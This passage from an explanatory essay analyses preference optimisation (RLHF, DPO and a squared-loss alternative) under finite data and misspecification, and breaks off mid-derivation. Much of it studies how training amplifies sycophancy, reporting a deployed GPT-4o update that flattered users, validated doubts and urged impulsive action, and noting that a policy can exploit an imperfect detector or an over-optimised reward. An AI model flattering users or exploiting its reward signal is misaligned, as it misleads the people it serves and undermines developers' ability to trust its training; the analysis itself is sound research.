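# Limits of population-level analysis in preference optimisation: sampling noise, misspecification and policy optimisation

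## What a population-level analysis assumes and what it can prove

Preference optimisation adjusts a language model during training using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers, and developers rely on it for qualities that are hard to write down but easy to recognise, such as tone or tact. Theorists mostly study an idealised form of it, with unlimited judgements, a model flexible enough to fit them, and an optimiser that finds the exact best solution. Their analysis is at the population level, meaning that it averages over every comparison that could have come up instead of only those collected.

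Real training starts from a finite set of comparisons, fits a network of fixed size and stops when the budget runs out. To see how far a population-level theorem applies to it, we need to know the steps from a single comparison to a finished model.

### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the field from a statistical perspective. Its running example comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the answer naming Ramaphosa, and a pairwise method takes only that preference from the exchange.

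To turn such verdicts into something a computer can maximise, most methods assume that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, its reward, and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 3 about 95%. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes none of them, and comparisons can never determine the absolute level of a score.

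Developers then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. It is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer. Writing $y_w$ for the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other, they minimise the logistic loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. A reward model that puts the preferred response 2 points ahead pays 0.13 for that comparison, and one that puts it 2 points behind pays 2.13.

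### From a score to a policy

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response, and in this role theorists call it a policy. The second stage of training looks for a policy whose responses score highly without straying too far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

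The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Developers want this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because a policy trained without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

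If the policy can be any distribution whatever, the problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. A little algebra turns the objective for each prompt into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy appears only in the KL term, which is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. This solution is the ideal tilted policy: it takes the reference policy and multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward. Suppose the reference gives two responses 90% and 10%, and the rarer one scores 2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$ the ideal tilted policy gives the rarer response about 45%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives 86%.

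Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. Developers instead approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, commonly proximal policy optimization, which repeatedly samples responses, scores them and moves the policy a small step. Fitting a reward model and then training a policy against it is called two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

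Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Taking logarithms in the formula for the ideal tilted policy and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from a difference of rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula expresses the chance of a preference through the policy alone. The last step puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$. With the shorthand $h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the logistic loss for one comparison becomes

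$$-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss. The quantity $h_\theta$ serves as the reward, and training needs only the stored comparisons, with no new sampling.

### One loss in two versions

Both methods fit a function $f(x,y,y')$, the predicted log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. In a reward model $f$ is a difference of scores. In DPO it is the corresponding difference in $h_\theta$. Write $p^*$ for the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. The loss then has two versions:

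$$\begin{aligned}
\text{population:}\quad & L(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y,y'}\big[\,p^*\log\sigma(f) + (1-p^*)\log\sigma(-f)\,\big] \\
\text{empirical:}\quad & \hat L_n(f) = -\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(f(x_i,\,y_{w,i},\,y_{l,i})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The population loss averages over all prompts and response pairs, and for each pair it uses the true proportion of people who would choose each response. Training can only minimise the empirical loss, which is computed from $n$ pairs and the verdicts the annotators happened to give.

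The statement "the population minimiser is X" means that X makes $L$ as small as possible. For the logistic loss and an unrestricted $f$, the minimiser is easy to find because one can treat each pair separately. If 70% of people prefer $y$, that pair's contribution to the loss is smallest when $\sigma(f) = 0.7$, which means $f = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. A lemma in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that a function minimises the population loss exactly when it equals the true log-odds of preference on essentially every pair.

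If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the true log-odds are differences of true rewards, so the minimiser recovers the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that this constant affects neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal tilted policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that two-stage RLHF and DPO reach the same best achievable value in this case. This equivalence can fail when the reward or policy class is too small.

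A training run can disappoint because of a bad objective, too little data, a small network or a poorly tuned optimiser, and the finished model gives few clues as to which. Population-level analysis leaves only the objective and the preferences, so any fault must lie there. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explicitly lets the policy be any distribution in order to study the objective apart from parameterisation and optimisation.

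### What a limit leaves out

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the population minimiser as the number of comparisons approaches infinity. A finite-sample guarantee is stronger because it bounds the error after $n$ comparisons and gives the probability, such as 95%, that the bound holds. In the founding DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues make the modest claim that the method enjoys "consistencies under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution".

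For those assumptions they cite *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021), which studies the classical problem of ranking a fixed set of items from paired contests. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of scores that minimises the empirical logistic loss. Two of the paper's observations show that "suitable" assumptions can be demanding. If the items fall into groups and nobody ever compares across groups, no amount of data can rank an item in one group against an item in another. And if one item wins all its contests, its best-fitting score is infinite, so the estimate does not exist. A unique estimate exists only when, however one splits the items into two sets, some item in each set has beaten an item in the other.

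Whether a dataset will meet that condition depends on how lopsided the contests are. Bong and Rinaldo's criterion uses the Fisher information, which measures how much a comparison reveals about the scores. Between two equal items it is 0.25 per comparison. Between items 6 points apart it is about 0.0025, a hundredth as much, because the result is nearly a foregone conclusion. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) contains a cruder bound that is easier to put numbers into. With $m$ items in a connected comparison design, $L$ comparisons for each compared pair and a strongest item whose odds against the weakest are $\kappa$ to 1, the estimate exists with probability at least

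$$1 - m(m-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{L}.$$

As $L$ grows, this tends to 1. For it to reach 95% with ten items, the bound requires 72 comparisons per pair if the strongest item beats the weakest nine times in ten, and 746 if it wins 99 times in 100. Fewer may well suffice in practice, since this is only a sufficient condition, but the limit is the same in both cases and so doesn't reveal the difference. Language models are harder still because, as Liu and colleagues point out, ranking theory deals with a fixed list of items with static scores, whereas a language model produces new responses to every prompt.

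A wide reward range similarly weakens bounds on policy learning. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) studies online RLHF, in which developers gather new comparisons during training. Earlier guarantees for the algorithms it examines contain a factor exponential in the largest reward $R_{\max}$. Under Bradley-Terry, the exponential of a reward difference equals the odds that people prefer one response to the other. If they prefer it 999 times in 1,000, the factor is already about a thousand, and a bound that large may guarantee nothing. Some researchers had conjectured that the factor was unavoidable. The paper refutes this with an algorithm that avoids it, which shows that the factor was a real weakness of the older algorithms and not inherent to preference learning. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*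 (2026) is part of the work that followed, which measures a policy's shortfall in preferences instead of raw reward.

Two methods can also share a population minimiser but need very different amounts of data to get near it. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted with a limit on the number of features it may use has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$ on the compared pairs. For DPO, they prove that the error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough. If $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, and we ignore constants that the theorem does not specify, DPO needs about fourteen times as many comparisons to reach the same error. Both errors go to zero as $n$ grows, so the two methods would look equal in a population analysis. The factor of fourteen may not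 carry over to real systems, because the task is artificial and the reward model's estimator is built to exploit the sparsity.

### Where the errors come from

Four kinds of error separate a trained model from the ideal.

| Source of error | How training departs from the ideal | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The dataset holds a finite number of pairs, and chance affects each verdict | More comparisons, or better-chosen ones |
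| Limited model capacity | No setting of the network's weights reproduces the population minimiser | A larger or more flexible model |
| Preferences that no score can represent | People's choices break the Bradley-Terry assumption | A richer model of preference |
| Incomplete optimisation | Training stops before the objective reaches its best value | Longer or better optimisation |

Preferences that no score can represent are the least intuitive of the four sources of error. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. No three numbers can satisfy this, so a bigger network does not help. Statisticians call both this problem and limited capacity misspecification, because in either case the truth lies outside the class of models that training can reach. Wills and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound for DPO with a separate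 term for each of the four sources. Two-stage RLHF fits both a reward model and a policy, so errors of capacity or optimisation can enter at either or both.

### From predicting verdicts to writing good responses

All of this concerns how well a model predicts which responses people prefer. Users care about the quality of the responses it writes, and a low loss on comparisons does not show that those responses are good.

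Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the trained policy, relative to the reference, has shifted probability from the response people reject towards the one they prefer. If $L^*$ is the smallest possible population loss, this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2\,(L(f)-L^*)}$. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best possible, and guaranteeing accuracy within one point requires an excess loss of 0.00005. They note that a policy can count as accurate on this measure and still favour the worse response, if the reference favoured it strongly enough, and that both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves.

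Shi and colleagues use a measure closer to what users see, the KL-penalised objective computed with the true reward. The algebra that gave the ideal tilted policy also shows that any other policy $\pi$ falls short on this measure by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is now built from the true reward. This KL divergence averages over the responses the trained policy generates, whereas the training loss averages over the pairs that annotators compared. Optimisation drives these two distributions apart because its purpose is to make some responses more common than they were.

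A reward model with a small average error can still produce a very bad policy. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses is of a peculiar kind that is truly 1 point worse than the rest, but the reward model scores it 5 points better. The model scores everything else correctly. Its average error over the reference policy's responses is then only 0.006. If pairs are drawn from that policy, the peculiar kind appears in about two comparisons per thousand, so a test on held-out comparisons would barely detect the error. But with $\beta = 0.5$, the exact optimum for this reward model multiplies the odds of the peculiar kind by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so that it makes up 96% of the policy's responses.

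*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures the distance between the two distributions with the chi-square divergence $\chi^2$, which is large when the policy often produces what the training data rarely contained. If $e$ is the reward model's error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\,|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\,[e^2]}.$$

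In the made-up case the last factor is only 0.19, but the one before it is about 30, and the average error on the policy's own responses comes to 5.7. More comparisons of the same kind shrink the last factor but don't directly change the other, which depends on coverage, meaning how well the compared responses represent those a candidate policy would produce. Liu and colleagues list how estimation error grows under optimisation among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

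### What survives the idealisation

Population results are still useful, and they are strongest when they show that an objective fails even with unlimited data. Suppose that, for some type of question, 60% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The population minimiser then scores the wrong answer about 0.4 higher. With 20 comparisons, there is roughly a 13% chance that most verdicts go to the right answer by luck. With 100 the chance is under 2%, and with a million it is effectively zero. More data therefore makes the bad outcome more certain. If the population objective already favours the wrong answer, fixing the problem requires changing the judgements, the objective or the model of preference, and a team that knows this can avoid paying for a larger dataset.

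A proof that the ideal policy behaves well supports a weaker inference about the trained policy, because sampling noise, limited capacity or imperfect optimisation can still make that policy behave badly. Even a negative result only describes what training approaches as data and optimisation improve, so a particular model may avoid the predicted fault because its dataset was small or training stopped early. A model may also show the fault for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

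## A theorem about sycophancy and the assumptions it rests on

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. For example, if a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising and adds that they think it does, a sycophantic model will agree, even though muscle does not turn into fat. Preference training often makes this tendency worse, and Shapira and colleagues (ICML 2026) offer a mathematical explanation. In one part of their argument, they take a reward as given and derive how the ideal tilted policy behaves under it. In the other, they start from people's preferences and derive the resulting reward. The two parts need different assumptions, so they are best kept separate.

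### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, so that the average of $A$ under a policy is how often that policy agrees. Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

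(In the paper, $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight, so its formulas look slightly different.) The proof starts from the ideal tilted policy, which multiplies the probability of each reference response by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Its average of $A$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]$ leaves the covariance. Agreement rises exactly when the reference policy's agreeing responses get larger multipliers on average than its correcting ones. The same identity holds for length, politeness or any other measurable property.

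Since every response either agrees or corrects, the covariance reduces to a comparison of two averages. Let $p$ be the share of reference responses that agree, $m_1$ the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among those responses, and $m_0$ the average among the correcting ones. After training, the share that agrees is

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. If 30% of reference responses agree with the false belief, every agreeing response scores 1.0, every correcting response scores 0.5 and $\beta = 0.5$, then $m_1/m_0 = e^{2}/e^{1} \approx 2.7$, and agreement rises from 30% to about 54%.

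When the KL penalty is strong (large $\beta$), $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change in agreement is close to $p(1-p)\Delta/\beta$, where the mean gap $\Delta$ is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. In the example, this approximation gives a rise of 1.05 percentage points at $\beta = 10$, where the exact figure is 1.06, and 21 points at $\beta = 0.5$, where the exact figure is 24. Shapira and colleagues also prove a version averaged over prompts: if agreement and reward have a positive average covariance under the reference policy, then agreement rises for every $\beta$ above some threshold. The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a given $\beta$ counts as weak optimisation.

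All of this holds for any reward, including one fitted to fifty comparisons by a bad network. The idealisation so far is the assumption that the optimiser reaches the exact optimum over all possible policies.

### From preferences to a reward

Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two correcting ones, carry no direct information about whether agreement pays. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, with one response $y_1$ that agrees and one response $y_0$ that corrects, and define a bias statistic

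$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

$B$ is the average log-odds by which people favour agreement. Under Bradley-Terry the population minimiser recovers these log-odds exactly, so $\Delta = B$. The score lead of 0.5 in the example would arise if annotators chose the agreeing response 62% of the time in every mixed pair. With an exact optimiser and $\beta = 0.5$, this fairly mild bias is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 54%.

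The average has to be of log-odds, so $B$ can be negative even when annotators usually choose agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, and the tenth loses 99% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, yet $B$ is about $-0.09$, because the heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any win rate below 100%, so counting how often annotators side with the user doesn't determine the sign of $B$.

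*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* provides some evidence that real annotators lean towards agreement. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Raters may find such a response more supportive. They may also share the user's misconception, in which case the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this last point but do not test it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) builds on the same amplification argument but looks at a different source of bias in the judgements.

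### With twenty comparisons

Suppose the data are finite but everything else is ideal. The true tilt is 0.5 on every mixed pair for one prompt, and a developer collects 20 verdicts. Most of the verdicts favour correction about 9% of the time, and they tie about another 9% of the time. If a coin toss breaks ties, the estimated tilt has the wrong sign about 14% of the time. In those cases, the ideal tilted policy for the fitted reward agrees less often than the reference policy.

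An estimate with the right sign can still be far too large. About 17% of samples contain at least 15 verdicts for agreement out of 20. Fifteen such verdicts give an estimated tilt of 1.1 instead of 0.5, and at $\beta = 0.5$ this raises agreement to 79%, when the true preferences imply 54%. The optimiser multiplies an error in the scores by $1/\beta$ before exponentiating it, so stronger optimisation (a smaller $\beta$) requires more comparisons for the same accuracy in the final policy.

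A real reward model pools comparisons across prompts, so it may accurately learn a bias that runs through thousands of prompts even though each one contributes a single verdict. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a general rule that agreement is good even from a dataset with people on both sides of every issue. But pooling can also carry that rule over to prompts where annotators had no such bias, and the population analysis doesn't show how often that happens.

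### When the average score misleads

The mean gap is a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak. Suppose the starting point is still 30% agreement, but agreeing responses score 0, except for 1% of them that score 5, while all corrections score 0.5. The average agreeing response scores 0.05, so the mean gap is clearly negative and the simple rule predicts less sycophancy. At $\beta = 5$ the rule is right, and agreement falls to 28%. But agreement rises to 39% at $\beta = 1$ and to 97% at $\beta = 0.5$, because the rare high-scoring responses barely affect the average but gain much more weight under an exponential. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few very high-scoring corrections eventually reverse a trend towards agreement.

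Agreement can increase even when a few very low scores make the mean gap negative. The gap was negative in the earlier case, where one agreeing response in ten was terrible. But an optimised policy mostly stops writing the terrible responses, so they no longer count against agreement. With $\beta = 1$, agreement rises from 30% to about 37%. It falls only if $\beta$ is above roughly 10.

With finite data, the rare high-scoring responses also create a coverage problem. They make up only 0.3% of the reference policy's output, so under strong optimisation the direction of the change depends on responses that annotators have rarely seen.

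### When the reward model is wrong

If people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, a reward learned from unlimited data can still have a gap with the opposite sign from the bias. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example of four responses, two agreeing ($a$ and $b$) and two correcting ($c$ and $d$). People prefer $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time and $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time, which no set of scores can reproduce. The bias statistic is $+0.32$, mostly because of the 98%. The best-fitting scores cannot match all three percentages, and they give a mean gap of $-0.07$. A team that measured its annotators' bias perfectly would therefore expect weak optimisation to increase sycophancy, when it would actually reduce it slightly.

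Their last theorem on the subject limits how far this can go. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute difference, over mixed pairs, between the true preference probabilities and those the reward model implies. Suppose also that all of these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\Delta \;\ge\; B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

The denominator appears because log-odds change quickly near 0 and 1. Moving a probability from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 to the log-odds, while moving it from 94% to 99% adds 1.8. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bias must exceed about 0.56 before the theorem guarantees a positive gap. The bias in the running example is only 0.5, so the theorem does not rule out that a reward model off by five percentage points on average reverses the sign of the bias.

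With more lopsided preferences, the guarantee disappears. If $\delta = 0.01$ and the average error is still five points, the threshold is 5.05. But the bias cannot exceed 4.6 when every probability is at most 99%, so it can never satisfy the condition.

The theorem is stated for the population minimiser, but its proof never uses the fact that the reward is a minimiser. The inequality therefore also holds for a reward model fitted to a small dataset, provided that $\varepsilon$ is that model's error. This makes the theorem the most useful of the results for real systems. A finite-sample guarantee would also require a bound on $\varepsilon$ after $n$ comparisons, which the theorem does not provide.

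### A penalty that cancels the change

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy from the two-group formula. Subtract a penalty

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\ \beta\log(m_1/m_0)\}$$

from the reward of every agreeing response to a prompt with a false belief, and the ideal tilted policy agrees exactly as often as the reference did, or less often if it already would have. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would otherwise have produced. In the first example the penalty is 0.5, which simply removes the score lead.

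The penalty is also sensitive to rare responses. In the example where 1% of agreeing responses score 5, it is zero at $\beta = 5$, about 0.4 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.2 at $\beta = 0.5$, so a penalty calibrated at one strength of optimisation can be much too small at another. Applying the penalty also requires a detector to identify, during training, responses that endorse the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They leave it to future work to measure whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder ones do.

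### Tests with public reward models

To measure how often the reward favours agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues built prompts from questions in quiz and reasoning datasets and a collection of common misconceptions. In some prompts the user hesitantly suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses by instructing a model either to support the user's stance or to put accuracy first. They then scored the responses with three public reward models, which had between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

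On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's reply. It was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one didn't reduce it. On most prompts, though, the correcting responses had the higher average, and there the mean-gap rule predicts *less* sycophancy. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as on how many are positive.

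Some of the measured gap may come from differences other than agreement. Different instructions produced the two sets of responses, so the agreeing ones may also sound warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Also, not every prompt contains a clear falsehood. In one of their samples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

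The second step tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N, which draws N responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. This is partly expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But the responses came from a different language model than those used to measure the gap, so the result does show that the sign of the gap carries over from one set of responses to another.

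Best-of-N can test the direction of the change in agreement but not its size, because it depends only on how the scores rank. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change under best-of-N equals $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of reference responses that score lower than a given response. If 30% of responses agree and all of them score higher than every correction, best-of-4 agrees 76% of the time, whether the gap in scores is 0.5 or 0.01. The ideal tilted policy with $\beta = 0.5$ would agree 54% of the time with the larger gap and 30.4% with the smaller one.

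These reward models were trained on finite data, so the experiment goes beyond the population theorem. Their errors are not small. *Reward model for HH-RLHF*, by the Hugging Face user weqweasdas, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model, probably one of the three tested, matches the human verdict in 77.6% of comparisons from the dataset it was trained on, and in 69.4% and 64.2% of comparisons from two others. OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2* reports 69.25% on one dataset and 61.57% on another for a smaller model, probably also one of the three. Human verdicts are noisy, so even a perfect reward model would score below 100%, and $\varepsilon$ can't be inferred from these figures. Still, the link from score to behaviour was in the predicted direction, even though these models are far from any population limit.

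The experiment does not establish the link from preferences to score, because nobody measured the bias statistic of the annotators who supplied the training data. A positive gap on a given prompt might reflect what those annotators wanted or an error that more data would have removed, and the results would look the same either way.

Shapira and colleagues also compare a model before and after reinforcement learning with PPO, and find more sycophancy after. This is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because the finished model was trained on a different reward. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, using a reward model that scores each short segment of a response separately, so we can't infer what that reward favoured from the gaps measured with the three public models. They report a KL weight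 of 0.01. At that value, an exact optimiser would multiply the odds of agreement by about 150 for a lead of 0.05 in total reward. That is far from weak optimisation, and PPO doesn't reach the exact optimum, so neither the mean-gap rule nor the two-group formula describes this training run well. The rise in sycophancy is compatible with the theorem, but also with several other explanations.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse "an asymptotic RLHF limit", with unlimited data for the reward model and exact optimisation of the policy, and that misspecification or overoptimisation (pushing a learned reward so far that true quality suffers) could alter the effects they predict. They also say that their mechanism operates underneath these complications. That is a reasonable reading of the best-of-N results for the step from reward to policy, but it remains an expectation for the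 step from preferences to reward, since the examples above show that noise and misspecification can each reverse the sign.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the 27th the company changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

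OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

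Much of this fits the theorem. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI acknowledges, and giving more weight to a reward that favours agreement should produce more agreement, even if no individual's preferences have changed. If the primary reward scores correction 0.5 points above agreement and the feedback signal scores agreement 1 point above correction, the combined reward favours agreement once feedback has more than a third of the weight. The person who gives the thumbs-up is also usually the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to be the worst.

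But we can't tell from the episode whether biased preferences were the cause. Users may have preferred the flattering answers, in which case a perfect model of their preferences would have led to the same result. Or the reward model may have represented their preferences inaccurately. People rate only some of the answers they receive, and they rate them one at a time, so a network trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could overestimate how much users in general value agreement. Or optimisation may have pushed the model towards responses where a roughly accurate reward was no longer accurate. All three would have given OpenAI the same sycophantic model, and the favourable user trial doesn't rule out the last two, because people can like a model overall and still dislike its flattery.

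Telling these causes apart would take separate training runs. One could retrain the reward model on more feedback of the same kind and see whether its bias towards agreement shrinks, as it should if sampling noise caused it. One could also hold the reward fixed and vary the strength of optimisation, or ask independent raters to judge mixed pairs and compare the log-odds of their choices with the reward model's scores. OpenAI's posts report none of these comparisons. The update also changed several things at once, so the posts don't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the feedback signal.

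## One label per pair: how DPO treats a noisy comparison as certain

Many preference datasets record only one annotator's choice for each pair of responses. Even if 60% of people prefer response A to response B, A's observed win rate is either 0% or 100%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO is badly suited to such data because its loss fits log-odds, which are infinite at 0% and 100%.

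### From one verdict to an infinite score

Suppose A and B are the only possible responses to a prompt and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. Let $u$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the winner against the loser. The DPO loss for one comparison is then $-\log\sigma(\beta u)$.

With unlimited data and $\beta = 1$, the population minimiser gives A 60% and B 40%. If the data contain only a single verdict for A, the loss falls from 0.51 when the policy gives A 60% to 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, and it approaches zero only as B's probability does. The empirical optimum therefore gives A 100%. In 40% of cases the one annotator chooses B, and the optimum then gives B 100%, even though most people prefer A.

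With only one label for the pair, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the preferred response however large $\beta$ is, because infinite log-odds divided by any finite $\beta$ are still infinite. With unlimited data, $\beta = 10$ would hold A at 51%.

Repeated verdicts on the same pair make the infinity less likely fairly quickly. Three verdicts all agree 28% of the time, and ten agree only 0.6% of the time. But three verdicts still give B the majority 35% of the time, and a 2–1 split produces a 67/33 policy favouring whichever response won. Unanimity is more common when the preference is stronger. With the true preference of 80% that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use as their example, three verdicts agree 52% of the time.

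The reward model in two-stage RLHF has the same problem in principle, since the best-fitting score for an item that wins every comparison is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem does less harm there because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. If reward training ends with A 3 points ahead, the KL penalty can still limit how strongly the policy favours A, and the ideal tilted policy gives A 95% at $\beta = 1$ and 57% at $\beta = 10$. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

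### A squared loss with a finite target

Their remedy is to use the preference probability itself as the reward, in place of its log-odds. The reward of a response becomes the chance that people prefer it to a response drawn from $\mu$, the distribution that supplied the compared responses. This reward lies between 0 and 1. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$, the ideal tilted policy must then satisfy

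$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} = \frac{p^*(y\succ\mu)-p^*(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta},$$

and the right-hand side can never exceed $1/\beta$.

Nobody observes these probabilities, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues substitute the verdict, which is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. They prove that fitting the left-hand side to the verdict divided by $\beta$, with a squared loss, has the same population minimiser. Each stored comparison counts once in each order. With the winner first, the left-hand side is $u$ and its target is $1/\beta$. With the loser first, it is $-u$ and its target is 0, so the average is

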